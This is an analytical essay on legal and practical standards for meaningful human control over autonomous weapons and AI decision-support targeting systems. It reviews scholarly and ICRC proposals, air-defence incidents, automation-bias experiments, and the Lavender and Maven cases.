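An assessor who sets a minimum score for each criterion must be able to justify it. The justification can come from the existing law of war, the weapons that armed forces already use, or a ban on particular kinds of weapon. These lead to different minimums, so a ship's missile-defence gun that easily meets one may fail another.

### Existing law as a floor

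One state may take "meaningful human control" to require a person's approval for everything the weapon does, another may accept a veto, and a third may think that writing the program is control enough. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, does not choose between them. She asks which readings existing law should rule out, and argues as follows:

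1. States often agree on a vague principle first and work out its meaning later. The bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering already work this way. They settle the extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest.
2. Whatever "control" means, every attack must satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions.
3. Human control usually helps with this, because an operator with more control over an attack can take more precautions.
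4. Sometimes more control makes things worse. Suppose a commander can use either a piloted bomber or a precision-guided munition launched from far away. The munition puts no crew in danger, and its accuracy allows a smaller explosion, which is safer for civilians.
5. Existing law should therefore limit how anyone interprets human control. Crootof would reject any definition that puts control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

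"Floor" is a slightly confusing name because it refers to a minimum level of protection for people, and Crootof does not specify a minimum amount of control. In practice, her floor works more like a ceiling on control requirements, since an assessor can use it to reject demands that are too strict. Her main example is the 2014 standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which requires full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort. She thinks applying this standard to every attack would outlaw many existing weapons and leave both soldiers and civilians worse off.

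The bomber example shows that distance and accuracy can protect civilians, but because a person picks the target of a precision-guided munition, it does not show that civilians are safer when the weapon picks the target. Crootof suggests only that autonomous weapons may bring similar gains, which someone would have to test for each weapon and each kind of place.

Her rule is also unclear when soldiers and civilians have opposing interests. Requiring a ship's crew to identify every aircraft by sight before firing might save an airliner but lead to the loss of the ship. This reduces the risk to civilians but increases it for soldiers, and it is unclear from her wording whether that is acceptable. Many real disputes about control involve this kind of trade-off.

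Crootof deliberately leaves other questions open, including whether people must control the whole weapon or each attack, and whether the commander who sets the rules of engagement exercises enough control. She also does not think human control will close the gap in criminal responsibility when a careful operator's weapon does something nobody intended. She would deal with such cases through "war torts", a system of international liability that compensates victims.

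### Weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre drew their three components of control from current practice, and they also use it to argue where the minimum should be set. They consider it impractical to adopt any definition that excludes weapons in uncontroversial use, including weapons that make civilian casualties less likely.

Horowitz and Scharre's most useful case is automatic missile defence, because nobody presses a button for each target. They find human control in the system's rules of engagement, in the decision to switch it on, and in an operator who watches and can turn it off. They note that such systems have existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality.

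Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and allow a human override.

But a lack of controversy may only mean that few people have looked closely. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot's destruction of two allied aircraft in 2003 as a real example of the gap in responsibility. Elsewhere they class the Patriot as a human-supervised autonomous weapon, and they treat human control over such weapons as meaningful.

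### Has accepted practice already lowered control?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. The catalogue covers short-range guns and missiles, longer-range systems that defend an area, and defences against ballistic missiles. It describes each system's automated functions and how upgrades have changed them. Where Bode and Watts could find the data, it also gives two rough indicators of how much an operator can do: the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can handle at once.

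Many of the short-range systems, such as the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400, a longer-range system, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time. Using Sharkey's levels, they find that there can be no practical difference between approving an attack and vetoing it, because an operator who nominally has to approve may only have time to object.

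Bode and Watts conclude that operators have gone from actively controlling these weapons to passively supervising them. The remaining job is small but extremely difficult, because a person who has been watching a screen for hours must suddenly understand a complex machine well enough to overrule it. This change came about through decades of upgrades, without any government announcing it as policy, and Bode and Watts argue that it has become an unspoken norm for the appropriate human role.

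British statements give some idea of how this happens. Lord Astor, answering for the defence ministry in 2014, said that a human has to authorise the release of weapons even with the Phalanx gun. But Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British parliament that once a crew has put the gun in automatic mode, it can engage missiles without immediate human supervision. The two statements are consistent only if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorising every shot the gun then fires.

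Bode and Watts also examined five failures. Two were the Patriot incidents, and the other three destroyed airliners:

- **Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 (290 dead).** The captain of the USS Vincennes decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. During that time the ship's Aegis combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had passed to an American naval aircraft. The captain did not know this. A nearby frigate without Aegis, the USS Sides, had the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.
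- **Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, 2014 (298 dead).** A Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine apparently fired without the separate command and radar vehicles that normally accompany it. Its crew probably had no link to civilian air-traffic data. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the exact level of human control is uncertain.
- **Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 (176 dead).** An Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 launcher had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to an Iranian commander, they sought permission to fire but could not get through. They had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw.

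Officials mostly blamed human error. Bode and Watts reply that the crews had been put in a position where such errors were likely. Their point is fair, but the cases are weaker evidence that automation caused the errors. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats and the Sides was not, so Aegis was not the only difference. American commanders had also received more freedom to fire after an Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors the year before. Bode and Watts cite the Soviet destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 as similar, but a fighter pilot followed that airliner before shooting it down.

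The short response times and the failures also come mostly from different weapons. Bode and Watts report the six-second responses for short-range systems, whereas all five failures involved systems they class as area or ballistic-missile defences. They deliberately included weapons known for shooting down airliners, and did not count how often air defences worked properly. Much of their information comes from manufacturers and the press, and they warn that armed forces may not use every automatic function a weapon has.

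The study still seriously weakens the argument from existing weapons. It shows that governments can accept a weapon for decades without establishing whether its operators have time to judge anything. A minimum based on accepted practice will also drop whenever practice gets worse. If the next generation of guns reacts in three seconds and is used for ten years without a scandal, those guns will set the standard too.

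Bode and Watts would instead fix the minimum at the moment of use. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, its weaknesses, and the situation, and be able to question the machine's choices. They should also be able to abort. Bode and Watts want international law to make these conditions hard limits that good design or a restricted area cannot outweigh. These limits seem right for a system that might shoot at an airliner, but they are too strict for a gun defending a ship on an empty ocean, where the crew cannot examine each missile and making them try would mainly cause more sailors to die.

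### Minimums set by prohibition

A treaty could avoid defining "meaningful" by banning the weapons people are least likely to have control over. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that human control should guide such a treaty even if the text does not explicitly require it. The ICRC proposes two bans, with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. Article 36 welcomed this structure when the ICRC put it forward in 2021 and described it in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* as part of an emerging consensus.

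One proposed ban would cover weapons whose workings and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC derives it from the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons. Commanders have to direct an attack at a specific military objective and limit its effects. If they cannot tell what will set the weapon off, they cannot reliably do either. The same weapon might be predictable at sea and unpredictable in a town, so the ban would apply to particular uses as well as to designs.

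The ICRC is especially concerned about software that keeps learning after activation, and about swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways. A commander might know only the probability of each result. Artillery officers also work with probabilities, but a stray shell normally lands near the point they aimed at. A weapon whose learning has changed what it classifies as a tank could attack an ambulance at the other end of its search area.

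This ban's scope would depend on how states read it. The ICRC's proposal lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. A broad reading could include a weapon whose recognition software was trained in advance and then frozen, even after thousands of successful tests. A narrower ban would cover only software that changes during use. Someone would also have to decide how much understanding "sufficiently" requires, which is the problem the ban was supposed to avoid.

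The other ban would cover weapons that target people. Its wording, which the ICRC proposed as an addition to the 2026 draft, is much more definite. It applies to weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and to weapons whose target profile represents people. An inspector could check most of this by reading the profile.

The legal argument for this ban is that a person's status depends on context and can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected from attack, but may lose that protection if the aim is to help the enemy. Some states regard a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States, think it shows only a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave their arms or crawl towards the enemy for help. An army that released large numbers of weapons unable to recognise any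 of this might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds reasons from outside the battlefield. Police might adopt such weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire them. The ICRC wants states to act early, since bans have worked best when adopted before armies had the weapons. It cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers.

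For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. It would also limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and keep the weapons away from civilians. A user must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off as far as feasible. If this is not feasible, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

### The reply that existing law is enough

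According to the chair's report on the 2015 talks, which Crootof quotes, several states objected to the idea behind these proposals, finding meaningful human control "too vague, subjective and unclear". The report also recorded a concern that using it as a legal test could undermine existing targeting rules by making them ambiguous. This is a reasonable complaint about the phrase, but it has less force against a ban on weapons that target people, because such a ban does not depend on the phrase.

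A stronger objection to any new rule is that the law already forbids the use of autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, so a ban would only take away lawful ones. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem is left once a weapon meets every existing requirement. They mention accountability, moral responsibility and the danger that a faulty weapon will attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it.

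The United States made a similar case about landmines, arguing that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, were not unlawful in themselves. It was answering campaigners who had argued that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate and therefore already illegal. A government could make the same argument for a sentry gun with a timer that shuts it off.

The ICRC agrees that existing law is strict, and thinks a rigorous weapons review should already impose many of the limits the ICRC proposes. But it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits the law contains, so each government can reach its own conclusion. States first tried to restrict landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, with requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most then decided these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines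 and banned them in 1997.

This history supports a clear rule where case-by-case judgement has failed, although the ICRC admits that some military powers still refuse to give up their mines. The ban on targeting people would probably forbid a few lawful attacks. The ICRC says only that it finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic ones without a significant risk of violations. But even in a sealed border strip with no civilians, a gun would have to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. Until someone shows that a weapon can do this reliably, the ban is a better minimum than a promise to obey the law.

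### What follows for mines, missile defence and loitering munitions

Crootof, Horowitz and Scharre, Bode and Watts, and the ICRC all discuss missile defence. Crootof and the ICRC also discuss mines, and the ICRC discusses loitering munitions. The other verdicts below come from applying each test to weapons that its source does not assess.

| Source of the minimum | Mines | Missile defence | Loitering munitions |
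|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law (Crootof) | Depends on the mine and its use; states disagree | Acceptable; demanding more control may endanger the crew | Acceptable if every foreseeable strike is lawful |
| Existing weapons (Horowitz and Scharre) | Anti-personnel mines are too controversial to set a standard | Acceptable | Probably acceptable against radars; little precedent for wider targets |
| Control at the moment of use (Bode and Watts) | Fail, since nobody can question the mine's choice | Doubtful in automatic mode | Fail unless an operator can check targets and abort |
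| Prohibitions (ICRC) | Ban those triggered by people; restrict the rest | Allow within limits | Ban those that target people; restrict the rest |

The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not cover anti-vehicle mines, but many of them would still break its restrictions. A mine that cannot distinguish a tank from a bus is not limited to targets that are military by nature. The restrictions would also require a mine to have a way of becoming harmless, which a 1907 treaty already required of sea mines in some situations where the user lost control of them.

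The ICRC's limits suit a gun that fires at missiles far out at sea, but they fit less well with defences like Iron Dome, which protect populated areas. Read literally, a rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians would forbid using these defences in automatic mode where civilians need protection from rockets. States would have to write an exception, perhaps one that considers where the debris will fall.

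The ban on targeting people also protects fewer people than its name suggests. The ICRC counts tanks, fighter jets and warships as objects, so an air-defence system could still attack a crewed aircraft autonomously. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat occupied vehicles like people for this reason, although the ICRC's line is easier to draw from a target profile.

For loitering munitions, the type of target matters most. The ICRC's rules would prohibit a munition that targets soldiers or the civilian trucks soldiers sometimes use. One that targets radars could be legal, and the ICRC accepts that a commander attacking a whole air-defence network may consider what destroying each radar contributes to the larger attack. The commander would still have to limit the search and ensure that the munition disables itself if nobody can supervise it. The ICRC does not suggest a time limit, so a treaty would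 have to set one or leave it to each commander.

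## Checking whether operators have control in practice

A weapon can formally meet any of these minimums while its operator merely approves what the machine proposes. For example, the manual may require a person to confirm every target, and the log may record each confirmation, even if the officer on duty confirmed forty targets in ten minutes. To find out whether operators judge the targets themselves, an assessor has to watch them at work or examine their records.

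Much of the recent evidence comes from decision-support systems, which recommend targets but leave the attack to people. SIPRI (2025) compares these systems with autonomous weapons and recommends that states consider whether decision support needs its own diplomatic process. Although the law and diplomacy may differ between the two, an officer approving a list of targets and a sailor supervising an automatic gun can both end up accepting a machine's output because they have no time to check it.

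### What an assessor can observe

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Compare the times of each proposal and approval in the log | A quick approval may follow hours of earlier study, and a slow one may follow a coffee break |
| Information shown | Sit at the console during an exercise | Operators may never open the extra screens |
| Rate of rejected suggestions | Count refusals in the log | A low rate may mean good software or careless officers |
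| Systems per operator | Check duty rosters for the busiest hour | Averages hide sudden surges |
| Whether a stop order arrives in time | Run timed trials at full range, with jamming | A fast link is no help to an operator who notices the problem too late |

The rejection rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret without the software's error rate. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and officers refuse only 1 per cent, at least 9 in every 100 proposals are wrong and go ahead anyway. In war, nobody knows the true error rate at the time. In exercises, though, an assessor can plant false proposals among the real ones and count how many the officers catch. The assessor should also count the correct proposals they refuse, since an officer who refused everything would catch every planted mistake.

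Planted errors are especially useful when the software is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people relied too heavily on automation more often when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make users worse at noticing the mistakes that remain.

The assessor should ask what on the operator's screen could reveal that a proposal is wrong. A picture of a truck with a box around it and the label "launcher" gives the operator only the software's classification and the image it was based on. A report from a human observer or a map of nearby schools could show that the proposal is wrong.

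The number of systems per operator matters for "loyal wingman" drones, which fly alongside a crewed fighter under its pilot's supervision. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites doubts about whether pilots in action have time to manage the drones. If a drone quickly listed several targets, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft among them. An assessor should test pilots while they are flying, since a test at a desk would leave out most of the workload.

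To check whether an operator can stop an attack in time, the assessor has to add up the time the operator takes to notice a problem and decide, the delay in the communications link, and the time the weapon takes to respond. The total must be shorter than the time between the weapon's choice of target and the strike. Operators also need to know when they are allowed to intervene. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls for guidelines on this. Without them, an operator may hesitate to stop an attack for fear of being blamed if the attack was lawful.

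All of these measurements should include the end of a long shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert. Fatigue did not reduce detection when people had the cues, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may therefore be less likely to ask for a second opinion when one is most needed.

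### A time budget

Suppose that software at a headquarters proposes targets, that one officer must approve or refuse each of them, and that a proper check takes four minutes: 10 seconds to read the proposal, 30 to study the picture, 120 to compare it with a source the software did not use, 60 to look for civilians nearby and 20 to decide. The officer can then check 15 proposals an hour.

| Alerts per hour | Seconds available for each | Alerts the officer can check fully | What fits if each alert gets equal time |
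|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | All | The whole check |
| 15 | 240 | All, without a break | The whole check |
| 30 | 120 | Half | Everything except the independent source |
| 60 | 60 | A quarter | Reading, looking at the picture and deciding |
| 180 | 20 | One in twelve | Only the decision |

Control weakens above 15 alerts an hour because the officer has to start skipping steps. At 60 an hour, approval is nominal because the officer still reads every proposal and looks at every picture but has no time to consult anything that might contradict the software.

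The number of mistakes that get through rises faster than the number of alerts. Suppose that 5 per cent of alerts are wrong and a full check catches 80 per cent of those. At 15 alerts an hour, an officer who fully checks every alert approves 0.15 wrong targets an hour, or about one every seven hours. At 60 an hour, three alerts are wrong. If the officer fully checks 15 of the 60 at random and approves the rest, 2.4 wrong targets an hour get through, which is sixteen times as many mistakes from four times as many alerts.

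Alerts tend to come in bursts, so they can queue up even when the average rate is acceptable. If 12 alerts an hour arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of eight minutes before the officer begins a check. A mobile missile launcher may have left by then, so the officer will be tempted to hurry.

An officer whose approval is required before each attack could refuse every proposal there is no time to check. But approval becomes nominal when commanders expect the officer to answer every proposal, and usually to say yes. If the officer has only a veto, as at Sharkey's level 4, the weapon attacks whenever the officer does not get to an alert in time.

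Commanders can respond by adding staff or slowing the software down. Five officers sharing 60 alerts would have 12 each. If commanders do neither, they have chosen to give their officers less time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions required by law. This seems right when the force controls the pace, but a ship's crew facing incoming missiles does not control it.

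### Experiments on following a machine's advice

An operator with plenty of time may still defer to the machine. This tendency, called automation bias, is central to Sharkey's case against letting a program choose the target, and researchers have since tested it in tasks that resemble military ones.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each person played ten rounds in which they judged whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing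 and training" or was still being tested.

People changed their answers in about 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the adviser had been extensively tested, and less often when they had done well during practice. Holding other factors constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators more trusting, although the differences are modest and the experiment did not train anyone.

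Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated switches to the right answer from switches to the wrong one. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

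In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. These figures count all rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, using a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

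The study gives some evidence that military training helps, but the comparison is imperfect. Members of the public had taken the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common. They got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The cadets were volunteers from a single academy.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust much more common than overtrust. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who kept an answer that was already right was not rejecting advice. The cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which comes to roughly 520 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly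 all of these.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight pictures in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

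| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. In the laboratory, having the robot physically present rather than projected on a screen made no clear difference to people's decisions. Online, a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid. An assessor should not expect a plain interface to prevent overtrust.

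Participants had some reason to defer to the robot in this experiment. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and they weren't told during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who is unsure and cannot check may sensibly listen to an adviser who seems competent. Participants who were more confident at the start resisted the robot more often.

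An Australian experiment had almost the opposite result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and the cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

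The two results are compatible if people defer mainly when they cannot see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had to remember something they had seen for less than a second, while the Australian cadets could see the stranger throughout. An officer reading a name on a list of suspected fighters is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants, which is another reason to check whether the screen shows independent information.

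The largest recent military study also found more distrust than deference. According to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants tended to resist the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the advice reduced this resistance and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Explanations could also make wrong advice more convincing, so an assessor should deliberately include wrong advice with plausible explanations in the test.

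Advice can also affect moral judgements that have no agreed right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 30 cadets changed their answers. The proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, an officer who sees only one recommendation may judge proportionality differently from an officer who also sees the case against it.

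### From the laboratory to combat

Because the researchers assigned advice at random, these experiments can show that the advice changed people's answers. They can also compare interfaces, which would be difficult and dangerous in battle. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures have reduced overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals, and an army could easily test them in an exercise.

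The percentages do not transfer to combat. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Their robot disagreed at random half the time, and an army would be unlikely to keep software that unreliable. Operators may check less when software is nearly always right, so an experiment full of wrong advice could underestimate the danger. It could also overestimate it, because real officers have colleagues, other sources of information and legal advisers.

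Fear and time pressure are hard to reproduce in tests. An operator in combat may lose friends by hesitating, and so has reason to accept a warning of attack. An operator in a safe headquarters who might kill a family has more reason to wait. Civilian medicine offers some evidence on time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, found clear automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases, and time pressure seemed to make the effects of that bias worse.

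Surveys of officers' opinions are even further from combat. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers may not match what they would do at a console after ten hours on duty. The best available test is probably to have the actual crew operate the actual system at a realistic pace, with planted errors, though even this won't reproduce the fear of combat.

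### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the clearest wartime case, and the only case discussed here that involves a weapon able to select and attack targets by itself. Its batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by an automated aid. The units' habit of relying on automatic settings made it worse.

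Accounts differ on how much time the operators had. Cummings reports that they had ten seconds to use their veto, while the British defence ministry's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry also found that training had focused on recognising threats and paid too little attention to false alarms. Extra time is of limited use to a crew whose display repeats the computer's mistake and who have not practised looking for one, even if a minute would look generous in a log of decision times.

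The case supports Bode and Watts's view that supervising an air-defence system can be extremely difficult, but two accidents cannot show how often operators fail.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system, so people decided on the strikes it contributed to. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* lists it with Gospel and Where's Daddy, two other systems that Israel has used in Gaza at stages from finding a target to attacking it. Israel's use of software to help produce targets is well established, but how carefully officers checked the results is still disputed.

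The most serious allegation comes from anonymous Israeli sources, one of whom reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, according to Amoroso and colleagues. In the time budget above, 20 seconds is enough only for the decision itself. The Israeli military replied in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

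Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original account. They think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of certainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, more of the responsibility would lie with commanders. An officer could spend ten minutes confirming that a name met the required level of confidence, and the strike might still be reckless if commanders had set that level too low. An assessor should therefore ask who set the level, when they changed it and why.

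The alleged speed of 20 seconds per name would also have been a choice, because a long target list does not by itself force anyone to check names that fast. One reader of Schneier's blog quotes *Black Box Warfare* as giving a total of more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. At four minutes per name, twenty officers working eight-hour shifts could check 37,000 names in roughly 15 days, or about 2,470 hours of work in total. Four minutes may still be far too little to decide that someone is a lawful target.

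The logs could largely settle the dispute about time, but the Israeli military holds them. Until independent investigators see such records, both the 20-second figure and the claim of independent examination remain unverified. The figure was alleged by people who may have been in a position to know, while the claim comes from the military itself, which is under criticism.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

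The American strikes on Iran in 2026 also involved decision support from the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) gives a similar figure from *The Washington Post* for American forces alone. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven had supported nearly all of some 13,500 American strikes by the end of June.

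It is much less clear whether people checked these targets properly. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September gave a similar warning about military AI.

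The number of strikes does not prove the critics right. Checking 1,000 targets for four minutes each takes about 67 hours, which nine people could do in one eight-hour shift. Even at an hour per target, 125 people could do it in one shift, and planners may have approved many fixed targets before the war began. How carefully targets can be checked therefore depends heavily on how many people check them. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American army unit using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. The army could use such savings to cut staff, which would leave each remaining officer with more targets to judge, or it could keep the staff, who could then check each target more carefully.

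The official American safeguard is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. This general policy does not describe what reviewers did in Iran, and Maven itself does not fire weapons.

A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that the deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This outsider's opinion does not establish that software proposed the school as a target or that a hurried officer approved it. Old intelligence or a human mistake could have led to the same result. Investigators would need records of who or what first proposed the target, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took.

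Careful checking would not answer every concern about such systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay on decision support distinguishes how the systems affect people's responses to recommendations from how they affect the number of lawful targets that armies can find and attack. An officer might correctly approve each of 1,000 strikes while nobody considers whether the whole campaign is worth the harm. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

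Records of civilian harm are another check, since faster targeting is easier to defend if it also makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased after the AI was introduced. This does not show that AI caused the increase, because an army may also carry out more strikes or loosen its rules in the same period.

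Hudson complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. An audit would be particularly useful because officers' memories of a busy night are unreliable, and auditors could use the system's timestamps to check how long each target stayed on the screen.

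## Reading the terms: how governments interpret "meaningful" and "appropriate" control

Suppose an audit shows that an officer approved each target in about 20 seconds. Whether this breaches the government's policy depends on how the policy describes the human role. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement", and Austria wants "meaningful human control". These phrases need interpreting, and at present each government mostly interprets its own.

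### Why the American directive requires judgment

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its glossary lists 17 terms, including "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

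The US government explained its wording in a paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018. It argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, by approving its recommendations reflexively. Someone who carefully decides to launch a homing missile does exercise judgment, although nobody steers the missile afterwards. The government also called "appropriate" "a flexible term", in a passage that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes.

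The United States has kept to this view. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that focusing on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", and that computers might perform some functions better than people. The legal scholar Masoud Zamani quotes both statements in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

The operator who acts by reflex is a good example, but Article 36 uses a similar one to argue for human control. The example therefore counts only against people who think control means operating the weapon by hand. The word "judgment" also suits an armed force that wants weapons nobody can contact after launch, because a commander can exercise all the judgment beforehand.

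### What the directive permits

In practice, senior officials decide what is appropriate. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon has to pass their review twice:

1. **Before formal development**, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area its users intend, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review.
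2. **Before the weapon enters service**, a similar panel requires a demonstration that its controls, training and doctrine really do allow that judgment. The panel also wants a full legal review and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. A drone that hunts soldiers by itself would need the officials' approval, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also sets no maximum time or area. A munition that searches for nine hours complies if its commander intended it to search that long. If it cannot finish within the intended limits, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing.

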